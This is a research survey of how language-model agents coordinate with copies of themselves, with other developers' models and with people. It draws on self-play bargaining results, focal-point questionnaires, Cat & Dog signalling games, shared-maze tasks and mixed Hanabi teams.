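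| Game and partner | Score before | Best score after | Agreement before | Agreement after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Semi-competitive, with a person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, with a person | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Self-play made the model a much better partner for people in both games. Under strict competition, the model got better at reaching agreements with its copies but didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

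Most of the improvement came from learning the basics of the game. The original GPT-3.5 made invalid proposals, forgot what was on the table and invented items. In the semi-competitive game, scores with people rose over the rounds of training, but this trend disappeared once the researchers excluded games that ended without a valid agreement. Such large gains in basic competence could easily hide a smaller loss of compatibility.

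The agreement rates suggest that self-play may have weakened the model's ability to coordinate with people. Before training, the model reached agreement more often with people than with its own copies. After ten rounds, it reached agreement less often with people than with copies, by 20 percentage points in the semi-competitive game and 27 in the cooperative one. Some of this gap was human error, since people sometimes didn't finish reading long messages, and the agreement rates alone can't separate that from an effect of self-play.

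Liao and colleagues also ran a version that comes closer to separating compatibility from competence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on successful games before self-play began, so that it already knew how to play. Self-play then helped much less and soon stopped helping. In the semi-competitive game, starting from games generated by GPT-4, the score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 over two rounds, then fell to 3.6 in the third. The score with copies fell only from 5.8 to 5.6 in that third round. This pattern is consistent with overfitting to copies, but the evidence is weak, because when the model started from human games instead, the third round lowered its score with people only from 5.7 to 5.5.

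The researchers suggest several reasons why self-play worked better than earlier results had suggested it would. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself. More capable language models may also generalize better from self-play games. A model pretrained on text by many people can also behave like different people in different contexts, so playing with a copy may be more like practicing with a varied group. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. If the first is, longer training could still cause overfitting. Scores with people in the cooperative game had already begun to fall before the tenth round.

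### Changing the partner after joint training

More recent work often trains a whole team of language models together. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out that this assumes a fixed team, whereas agents on a network often belong to different parties.

A team can improve without either member becoming a better partner for anyone else. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) separates these effects by pairing old and new versions of an agent with old and new versions of its partner. Write $J_{ab}$ for the team's score, where $a$ is 1 if the agent is the trained version and 0 if it is the initial one, and $b$ does the same for the partner. The team's improvement then splits into three parts:

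$$J_{11} - J_{00} = (J_{10} - J_{00}) + (J_{01} - J_{00}) + (J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00}).$$

A team's improvement from training can be split into three parts. The first is what the trained agent adds with the old partner, the second is what the trained partner adds with the old agent, and the third is what they gain only when both trained versions play together. In one experiment with reinforcement learning agents, the first part was −0.119 even though the team had improved. With partners held out of training, the agent's score changed by −0.036, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

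Replacing a member of a language model team can cause a similar loss. *TeamTR* (2026) trained three Qwen models together, then replaced the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with a newer 8-billion-parameter model. The team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately dropped by 18%. Adjusting the new model on 500 sample contexts before it joined removed most of the drop. The mismatch was therefore fairly easy to repair for someone who could train the new model, but a company usually can't train another company's agent.

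*Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports even more dramatic results, but they are weaker evidence about coordination with strangers. On a planning task, two agents trained separately reached 16% accuracy as a team, compared with 96% for two trained together. But the separately trained agents scored only 11% and 14.5% on their own, so their low team score may reflect weak skills more than incompatibility. Swapping the roles of the jointly trained agents cut accuracy from 96% to 6%, which shows that each had learned a distinct job. An agent that coordinates well with strangers might still fail at a job it had never learned.

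*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) tested agents with unfamiliar partners, using pairs of models that debate grade-school math problems. It compared ordinary joint training with a method that prepares an agent for partners who behave differently than expected. Agents trained with the second method did better with separately trained models of other sizes. They were also up to 14.49% more accurate when paired with a small Llama model that had no such training. Ordinary joint training therefore left room for improvement with strangers, but it might still have been better than no joint training, which the comparison didn't include. Also, a weak debating partner causes trouble mainly by giving wrong answers, which is a different problem from following a conflicting convention.

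The benefits of fine-tuning can also carry over to unfamiliar partners. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) fine-tuned models to reason about what the other participant in a conversation thinks and wants, then paired them with models of various sizes without this fine-tuning. In most settings, the fine-tuned agents did better than a baseline, and the combined result for both sides improved. Training an agent to pay attention to its partner may transfer better than only rewarding success with one particular partner.

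### What a shared starting point changes

The agents with the worst cross-play scores in Hanabi and Diplomacy started from randomly initialized networks, so each run could adopt a different convention by chance. Two fine-tunes of the same base model, by contrast, start with the same language and many of the same defaults.

In the lever game, suppose the base model pulls lever 1 in 60% of games, so two copies match 52% of the time. If companies A and B each train it further in self-play, lever 1 starts with an advantage of 0.2 in both runs. Self-play strengthens this shared default, so both models will probably end up always pulling lever 1 and therefore always matching each other.

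The two models learn different levers if one deployment rewards the other lever enough. Suppose a match on lever 2 is worth $v$ to company B, while a match on lever 1 is still worth 1. At the start of B's training, the advantage of lever 1 is $0.6 - 0.4v$, which is negative if $v$ is greater than 1.5. B's model then moves to lever 2 and never matches A's. If the base model has almost no preference, a few chance outcomes early in training can lead the two models to different levers even when the payoffs are equal. This could easily happen with choices that rarely come up in pretraining, such as what a status code means in a company's new internal tool.

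The analogy with agents trained from scratch is therefore weaker the stronger the base model's default is. A shared starting point also helps only to the extent that training preserves it. Bakhtin and colleagues got the best results from the Diplomacy agent that did so well among human-like players when they stopped training early and never updated the human-trained network that proposed its moves during training games. In earlier work, *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further through self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* reports that the self-play version was stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated humans. Self-play after training on human games is probably the closest parallel to fine-tuning in the older work on games.

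Reinforcement learning can weaken other shared tendencies from earlier training when the reward favors something else. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that such training made initially cooperative language models opportunistic, though this is a failure of cooperation rather than coordination.

The evidence is mixed on how much language models have in common before specialized training. Sinishaw and colleagues found that copies of a model could often match each other's choices without communicating, but Hayler and colleagues found that even leading models struggle to coordinate with strangers. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that when two different models play Hanabi together, their score is between the scores each gets with copies of itself, whereas traditional self-play agents' scores collapse in mixed teams.

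The most direct test would be to fine-tune one base model in two separate self-play runs, then pair the two fine-tuned models with each other and with the base model. The mathematics debates are similar, but they paired models of different sizes. The test should also use a game that the base model already plays competently, so that better play can't hide a loss of compatibility. If the two fine-tuned models then matched each other less often than two copies of the base model did, self-play would have removed a default they used to share.

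## What language models choose when they must match without talking

Thomas Schelling asked his students how they would meet a stranger in New York City the next day if they couldn't arrange a time or place. Many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Agents trained from scratch in self-play lack this kind of shared knowledge. Language models might do better because they learn from text in which people repeatedly name the same landmarks, dates and numbers.

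A student could name Grand Central because it was the first place that came to mind, or after working out where a stranger would expect to meet. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested two theories of how people match their choices without talking. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players share beliefs about what others would choose without much thought, and choose accordingly. In team reasoning, each player looks for the rule that would work best if both players followed it. Given four US states and one Canadian province, a team reasoner might choose the province, even if hardly anyone likes it best, because "choose the odd one out" leads both players to a single answer.

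The researchers gave around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham multiple-choice questions with instructions to "pick" an option, "guess" a random partner's choice, or "coordinate" with that partner. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

### The coordination index

The coordination index is the match probability for two different people drawn at random from a group. If $n$ people answer a question with $K$ options and $m_j$ of them choose option $j$, then

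$$\mathrm{CI} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NCI} = K \times \mathrm{CI}.$$

Suppose ten people choose among five options and the counts are 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The index is $(30 + 2)/90 = 0.356$. Squaring the shares directly would give 0.42, which is too high because it also pairs each person with themselves.

The normalized index, NCI, makes questions with different numbers of options easier to compare. It is 1.78 in this example. Random choices would average 1 and complete agreement would give 5, the number of options.

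Both versions measure agreement inside one group, so they don't show how often members of two different groups would match.

### Open models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues gave the same questions, 14 from each city, to more than 20 language models. Their main analysis covers seven models whose weights anyone can download: three versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-oss with 20 billion and 120 billion. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind today's best. The researchers asked each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options. Under "guess" and "coordinate", they told the model that its partner was another language model.

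The table gives the average normalized index for people and for two of the model families, pooling the answers of all models in each family.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
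| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In Nottingham, most of the increase in human scores comes with "guess", as expected if people coordinate by predicting each other's first thoughts. In Amsterdam, guessing hardly helps and most of the increase comes with "coordinate", which fits team reasoning better.

Changing the instruction from "pick" to "coordinate" raises the models' scores much less than people's. People gain 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while Llama gains 0.22 and 0.29 and Qwen gains 0.15 in both. Llama models agree less when they have to guess another model's choice than when they choose for themselves. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared defaults rather than from reasoning about a partner. A model that doesn't reason about its partner can't make up for a default that fine-tuning has shifted.

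### Saturday night, Florida and the first item on the list

One Nottingham question offers five times of the week: Saturday night, Sunday night, Monday morning, Wednesday evening and Friday lunchtime. When they had to guess or match a partner's choice, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. An even split between two answers gives a normalized index of about 2.5.

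Aharon and colleagues then tried a "culture" prompt, which told the model to choose as someone from Nottingham would. The models now chose Saturday night almost every time, with scores between 4.67 and 4.78, which on five options correspond to match probabilities of 93% to 96%. So a sentence or two in the prompt was enough to make the models use relevant knowledge they already had.

The same prompt didn't help with a choice between Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match strongly favored Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first in the list, and their stated reason was often that another model would do the same.

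Choosing the first option is a perfectly good convention if both players see the same list. If they see different orders, it fails. Suppose a group of models always chooses the first option, and the three random orders begin with three different states. Each state gets 30 of the 90 answers, so the match probability is

$$\frac{3 \times 30 \times 29}{90 \times 89} \approx 0.33,$$

and the normalized index is about 1.6. Within any one order, the models would match every time. Two companies' agents could easily run into this problem if their software sorts the same files or meeting times differently. Choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet would avoid it.

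A "saliency" prompt, which recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, led the models to Ontario, the only Canadian province among the options. Their normalized index was 4.75 under "guess" and 4.96 under "pick". Under "coordinate" it was 2.86, nearly the same as the human score of 2.88, but the people mostly chose Florida, so a model that chose Ontario would usually fail to match a person. Aharon and colleagues write that the models chose Ontario almost exclusively, but this can't be true under "coordinate", since a score of 2.86 means that no option got more than about 76% of the answers.

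Models and people also differed on other questions. Offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize, people trying to match chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when nobody asked them to match. With the saliency prompt, they favored "win nothing". Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who were guessing mostly chose 2000, but models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

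Aharon and colleagues conclude that people rely more on cultural cues, while models favor structural ones such as centrality (being in the middle of the range). They suggest that this difference explains why the models did worse in Nottingham and why the culture prompt helped.

GPT-oss has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the higher ones improved agreement. At the high setting, GPT-oss-120B wrote convoluted arguments that often ended with it choosing the first item on the list. With the culture prompt, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, and red, the club's color. Both answers show knowledge of the city, but a partner who thinks for less time or doesn't follow football is unlikely to give them.

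### When different groups mix

Pooling answers from all seven models produces less agreement than grouping the models by family. The combined group still does better than people under "pick", but people do better on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate". Aharon and colleagues attribute the Llama group's strong results to the low diversity of its answers.

They also write in an appendix that people still beat the single-family groups on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate", but their own figures don't support this. Llama is ahead of people on both, and Qwen is ahead on "guess" and only slightly behind on "coordinate". The statement could still hold for the two GPT-oss models, which those figures leave out.

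Mixing models with people causes a larger loss. The researchers drew 50 answers from people and 50 from a mix of people and GPT-oss-120B, then compared the two scores. The table shows how much the normalized index changed when the group included the model.

| Questions and instruction | No added guidance | Saliency prompt | Culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | +0.09 | +0.52 | +0.24 |
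| Amsterdam, guess | −0.17 | +0.34 | +0.31 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | −0.54 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Nottingham, pick | −0.19 | +0.08 | +0.15 |
| Nottingham, guess | −0.68 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | −0.87 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The largest loss without added guidance, 0.87, occurred where people coordinated best. It brings their score of 2.18 down to about 1.31. If half of the mixed sample came from each source, we can estimate how often a person and the model matched. In a large mixed group, a quarter of the pairs are two people, a quarter are two answers from the model, and half are a person and the model. With $N$ for the normalized match probability of each kind of pair,

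$$N_{\text{mixed}} = \tfrac{1}{4}N_{\text{people}} + \tfrac{1}{4}N_{\text{model}} + \tfrac{1}{2}N_{\text{cross}}.$$

The people contribute $2.18/4 = 0.545$. The model's agreement with itself can't be below the chance level of 1 on average, so it contributes at least 0.25. This leaves at most $1.31 - 0.545 - 0.25 = 0.515$ for the last term, so $N_{\text{cross}}$ is at most 1.03. A person and GPT-oss-120B matched no more often than two players choosing at random would, give or take sampling error.

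The gains in the table may not reflect better matching between people and the model. When people pick for themselves, their answers vary so much that adding a model that agrees with itself raises the group's score. The saliency prompt can also help copies coordinate with each other while hurting coordination with strangers. It made the models agree on Ontario, but it increased the loss with people on Nottingham's "coordinate" questions to 1.04.

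The culture prompt reduced that loss to 0.49. It also raised agreement within both the Llama and Qwen families under every instruction in both cities, in one case from 1.82 to 3.00. However, the prompt both told the model to think like someone from Nottingham and changed its partner from another language model to a person from that city. The improvement may come from the hint about local culture, from knowing who the partner is, or from both.

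### Dividing discs with a human partner

Models and people coordinated well in another game that Aharon and colleagues studied, the Bargaining Table. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board with several discs on it. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares. If they agree about a disc, its owner gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

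One board has the blue player's square on the left and the yellow player's on the right, with five discs worth 12 points in total. The players get 6 points each if both assign every disc to the nearer square, but lose 2.4 points each if both claim everything. Distance gives them a shared way to divide the discs, although each also has an incentive to claim more than their share.

The researchers paired GPT-oss with recorded human play. Across the games, a person and the model earned a combined average of about 61 points, compared with 51.5 for two people, because the model behaved much like a cooperative player. The human partner averaged 18.8 points with the 20-billion-parameter model and 32.0 with the 120-billion-parameter one. More reasoning again did not reliably help.

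So GPT-oss-120B coordinates well with people when the board suggests a division, but badly when a match depends on knowing that people in Nottingham think of Saturday night. Generosity also helps in the Bargaining Table, since a player who gives up a contested disc avoids the penalty, but it doesn't help a player choose which day of the week to name.

### Models from five companies

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested leading models from five companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model answered 75 short, open-ended prompts, such as "A capital in Europe", and was told it would earn one point for every other model that gave the same answer. Answers that differed only in capitalization or punctuation counted as the same.

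GPT-5 scored highest, with 138 of a possible 300 points, and Gemini scored lowest, with 123. The five scores add up to 644, and each match gives a point to both models, so 322 of the 750 pairs of answers matched, or 43%. The scores are close together, which suggests that none of the five models had defaults far from everyone else's.

The models answered "Paris" when asked for a European capital, and all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. But they did not fully agree on "an island", "a moon" or "an AI model", which the author had expected to be easy. The models presumably learned from much of the same text, and naming the most likely answer is close to what pretraining teaches them to do.

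In its written reasoning on the island prompt, Claude mentioned looking for a "Schelling point answer", although the instructions never used that term. It had understood the problem, but that wasn't enough to predict which island the others would name. Hayler and colleagues found a more serious weakness in games such as Cat & Dog, where leading models also reasoned poorly about what their partner would do.

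The experiment had no equivalent of the "pick" instruction. One reader suggested asking the same models for short answers without mentioning points or partners. If they still matched 43% of the time, shared bias would be enough to explain the result. If they matched much more often when they knew about the scoring, that would show they were using information about their partners. The results from Llama and Qwen suggest that the difference might be small, but those are older models, and they had to choose from a fixed list.

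### Copies that know they are copies

Sinishaw and colleagues paired each of 13 models with a copy of itself. Both copies received a table of payoffs for between two and ten possible actions and gave a probability for each action. They had one round and could not communicate. A partner known to be identical, as in these tests, might be easier to predict.

In one example, the players get 3 and 2 if both choose A, and 2 and 3 if both choose B, so each prefers a different match. If their choices differ, they get nothing. In one standard game-theory solution, each player chooses their favorite option 60% of the time. They then match in 48% of games and average 1.2 each, or 2.4 together. The researchers score this total as 0 and the best joint total, 5 points, as 1. If each copy of the model chooses its own favorite, the score is −1.

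The two commercial models came close to the best joint result in many games. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four, including the simple matching game, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Some small open models also did well when both copies needed to make the same choice. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt, where both players do best by taking a risky action together.

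The researchers rotated the action labels so that a model couldn't appear to coordinate just by favoring the first action. This works only if the two copies see different rotations. If they see the same one, they can still match by always choosing the first action, so shared bias could explain the match.

When the copies had to choose differently, several open models scored below −0.5, which is worse than choosing at random. In a simple version with two options and equal payoffs, such a score would mean that the copies chose differently in fewer than 25% of games.

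GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in this type of game, equivalent to two copies choosing different actions 93% of the time in the simple version. Copies drawing independently from the same probabilities can differ at most 50% of the time. The score is well above that limit, so the copies must have used something that distinguished them, most likely their labels as Player 1 and Player 2. If both follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes A and Player 2 takes B", they always differ. But this rule is a convention, and a different model might assign the actions the other way round.

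Success in pairs didn't carry over to larger groups. The researchers also tested open models in two teams of two or three agents, leaving out commercial models because of the cost. In the team version of the matching game, both teams earned more when their members split among the actions in similar proportions. With two actions, only two models scored above the benchmark, and both scored just 0.13. With three actions, one of them, Gemma 4 e4B, fell to −0.12. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an agent in a team has to consider many more combinations of choices than an agent in a pair, which only has to match one other player.

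Larger open models did no better than smaller ones, so the researchers suspect that differences in training data or instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) matter more than size. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the 13 models differ in several ways at once, as do the models in the LessWrong experiment and the families that Aharon and colleagues compared. All three studies tested models as their developers released them, so they show that defaults differ between models but not how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning.

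## Language models from different developers as partners

Naming the same number or day is the simplest kind of coordination. Agents that work together also have to interpret each other's signals, describe things in compatible ways and divide up a job. They can fail because their conventions clash, or because they reason badly about the task or communicate badly. A large SP-XP gap points to clashing conventions, while a low score even when an agent is paired with a copy of itself suggests poor reasoning or communication.

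### When a signal is worth the risk

Hayler and colleagues use Cat & Dog to test whether models detect that they and their partner have no shared code. Alice, who sees the animal, can signal with the light without losing points, remove the wall to guarantee a total of 5 points, or end the game immediately for 1 point. Bob can guess the animal, for +10 points if right or −10 if wrong, or decline to guess for 0.5.

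Suppose that Alice signals with the light, that Bob will guess, and that Alice thinks he will read the light her way with probability $p$. The expected score is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10,$$

which is more than 5 only if $p$ is greater than 0.75. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, signaling is worth 0, which is less than Alice gets by ending the game.

Alice needs to be even surer if Bob might decline to guess. If he declines a quarter of the time, signaling is better only when $p$ is above 0.825. If he declines more than about 53% of the time, she should remove the wall even if she is certain that he knows her code.

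Bob's threshold is much lower. Once Alice has signaled, guessing beats taking 0.5 if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal. A slight preference for one code is enough to make him guess, so avoiding the risk is mostly up to Alice.

### Opposite codes that both seemed natural

Hayler and colleagues first tested models as "text agents", which read a description of the game and choose one action at a time. They explained cross-play in the prompt and told the models to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. Mixed pairs still averaged well below the 5 points that Alice can guarantee.

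Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it did well with a copy of itself. In its failed game with GPT-5.2, which used the opposite code, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better and that 5 points were safe, but it signaled anyway because 10 was possible. GPT-5.2 never considered declining to guess. The game failed because the codes clashed, but Gemini had also taken a risk that its own reasoning didn't justify. If GPT-5.2 had used the same code, the same poor reasoning would have earned 10 points.

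Other models did not use the light as a code. When the researchers gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. Bob learns nothing from this signal, so he guesses right only half the time. Grok averaged −0.75 with its own copy, which suggests weak reasoning rather than a clash with another developer's convention. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played correctly by removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess as Bob when they saw only a signal.

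After further development, Gemini also switched from a code that worked with copies of itself to removing the wall, which works with any partner. In a later test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played Alice in 20 games with four different models and scored exactly 5 every time, which is possible only by removing the wall.

### Programs that clash

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that play both roles, Alice and Bob, then paired one program's Alice with another's Bob. This separates skill from compatibility more cleanly, because each program is also scored when playing with itself. Five models each wrote six programs for Cat & Dog. The scores for pairing two programs by the same model come from only three pairs per model.

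| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

All five models wrote programs that worked nearly perfectly with copies of themselves, so their low cross-play scores come mainly from clashing conventions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each used the same code almost every time, which made each model's programs compatible with one another but didn't help them work with other developers' programs. Claude's programs clashed even with each other.

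Many of the programs tried to find a code by putting the words in order. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so light on meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so light off meant cat. Alphabetical order, applied correctly, also puts "off" before "on" and so gives the same code as the second group's. In German the order of the animals is reversed, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

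The same approach worked well when the order was obvious. In another game, the players could take a safe 8 points or earn 10 by using one of two equally good codes. Nearly all the programs followed the usual order, matching A with 1 and C with 2, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 points. Older zero-shot methods, which can't use the names, settle for the safe 8.

Labels and payoffs can also favor different choices. In one game, the agents could coordinate on a lever with a payoff of 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff. Either lever is a reasonable focal point, but these two models fail to coordinate when paired with each other.

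The most practical example is a tunnel with a section wide enough for only one agent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. If Claude's program controls the agent heading right, both agents wait. If the programs swap roles, both agents try to enter and block each other. Hayler and colleagues compare this game to a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Those cars came from the same company, so the problem there was probably that they were too similar.

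### New labels, German and a copy as partner

The researchers then changed the wording of Cat & Dog without changing the payoffs. When the signals were a red and a blue light instead of on and off, the GPT models removed the wall more often. This makes some sense because "on" and "off" suggest a code more strongly than two colors do. But Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had played correctly before, removed the wall less often. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point instead, and did so even more when the description was in German. New labels can therefore change how cautious a model is, as well as which code it prefers.

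Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy produced the most surprising result. This should help a model with a consistent code, because it can expect 10 points from signaling instead of 5 from removing the wall. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time. After being told this, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. It took more risk but still had no code that a copy could read. If Bob guesses, its expected score falls from about 3.75 to 0.25.

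Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also became less cautious, removing the wall only about half the time when they saw a dog, down from more than 95%. The copies that Sinishaw and colleagues tested did better, but each only had to choose one action from a table, whereas Cat & Dog players have to agree on what a signal means. Training a model with its own copies might encourage the same false confidence, though this experiment changed only the prompt.

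The models played safely when the prompt pointed out the problem. The text agents consistently removed the wall when given coordination-friendly definitions, which are short shared instructions such as a warning against arbitrary codes. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from the models not recognizing that they and their partners have no shared code, although weak reasoning about the partner may also contribute.

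### More reasoning sometimes helps

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat & Dog fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often concluded that a shared convention existed. Three newer models made the safe choice more often with more reasoning, although the size of the effect varied widely.

| Model | Removes the wall, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
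|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable overall than GPT-5.2 but removes the wall far less often, so general progress in AI has not reliably solved this problem.

### Hints with an obvious meaning

Models from different developers can coordinate very well when a signal has an obvious meaning. In the Hint-Guess game, each player holds cards marked with a number and a letter. One player knows which of the other's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. The hint might match the target exactly or share only its number or letter.

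Hayler and colleagues paired text agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with each other. The pairs won every game in three of the four types of situation and 92% of games in the hardest type. In one game, GPT-5.4 picked the wrong card even though the hint was identical to the target card, because it had worked out an elaborate code in which that hint meant something else.

Hanabi requires players to infer more from a hint, and the text agents did much worse at it. The researchers used a small version with a maximum score of 9 and one life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint about all the 1s in GPT-5.2's hand to point out a new card that was safe to play, but the hint also covered an older 1 that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many human players do, that a partner would only hint at useful cards, so it played the older one. The team lost its only life and scored 0. Both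 models understood the literal hint but followed different conventions about what it implied.

### Half a maze each

In longer tasks, agents can try to fix such misunderstandings by talking to each other. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested this with mazes on a six-by-six grid. Each of two agents saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could exchange up to 50 messages in any format. Their score was the share of the distance to the goal that they covered. If the shortest route has eight steps and they stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75.

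The researchers tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves, and some of them with other models. A model working alone received both half-maps, so it also had to combine them. Nearly all models did worse with a copy than alone. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, could solve mazes alone but scored only 0.39 with a copy, while two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88. Newer models have since replaced these.

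The drop was especially severe in models that the researchers describe as distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Grok 3 Mini, which xAI reportedly designed for its size without distillation, scored 0.90 with a copy of itself. Distillation might therefore remove some of the ability to collaborate even when a model can still do the task. But Grok 3 Mini is also a reasoning model, and reasoning models generally did better, so the comparison can't show how much distillation matters.

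Copies of the same model sometimes used clashing conventions too. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row then column, and the second read them as column then row. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. The first agent then accepted that a clear square on its own map was a wall and agreed to move into a real wall. Sharing defaults doesn't help if the model uses one of two formats at random.

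### Why it matters who speaks first

When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 typically opened by stating where the coordinates started, listing every square on its map and asking about the hidden ones. GPT-4.1 mini just mentioned a possible first move. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 tended to copy its loose style and plan only a step or two ahead.

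Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message, after which a second copy of the weaker model took its place. That one message substantially improved the scores of both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given away the solution. Much of the original problem was therefore the lack of a shared format, although o3's message also gave more complete information. Bringing o3 in later helped less because the weaker models had already settled into a poor way of communicating.

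Mixed pairs usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself, so skill explains much of the variation in their scores. Two weak models did about equally well with copies of themselves, so their results make it possible to look for compatibility separately from skill.

| Weaker model | With a copy | Gemini 2.5 Flash starts | Weaker model starts with Flash | GPT-4.1 starts | Weaker model starts with GPT-4.1 |
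|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

In all four comparisons, the stronger model did better with its own developer's weaker model than with the other developer's, by between 0.06 and 0.15. Differences in skill can't easily explain this, since the weaker model that did better with one partner did worse with the other. The margins of error are up to about 0.1, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that models from one developer share useful habits.

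After accounting for differences in strength, Davidson and colleagues also found that the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between copies of a model than between different models. Disagreement can be useful, though. When Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map, Grok 3 Mini pointed out the contradiction instead of giving in, and Gemini corrected itself.

### Mixed teams in Hanabi

When different language models play Hanabi together, their scores have not collapsed the way those of mixed teams of older self-play agents did. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points even when it took only a fifth of the turns.

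This is good evidence against a general collapse in coordination, but clashing conventions could still cause a smaller loss. A stronger player could raise the team's score even if its partners misread some of its hints. The models may also rely mostly on the literal content of hints, which would make them compatible but limit their scores, which are lower than those of experienced human players and specialized agents.

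The scoring also makes failures look milder, because a team that lost all its lives kept the points it had earned. Earlier research on zero-shot coordination usually gives such a team 0. The experiment covered only two models, which used the same software and instructions. Agents from different companies often use different software, and the researchers found that changing the prompt could change a model's strategy considerably.

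### Copies working on the same code

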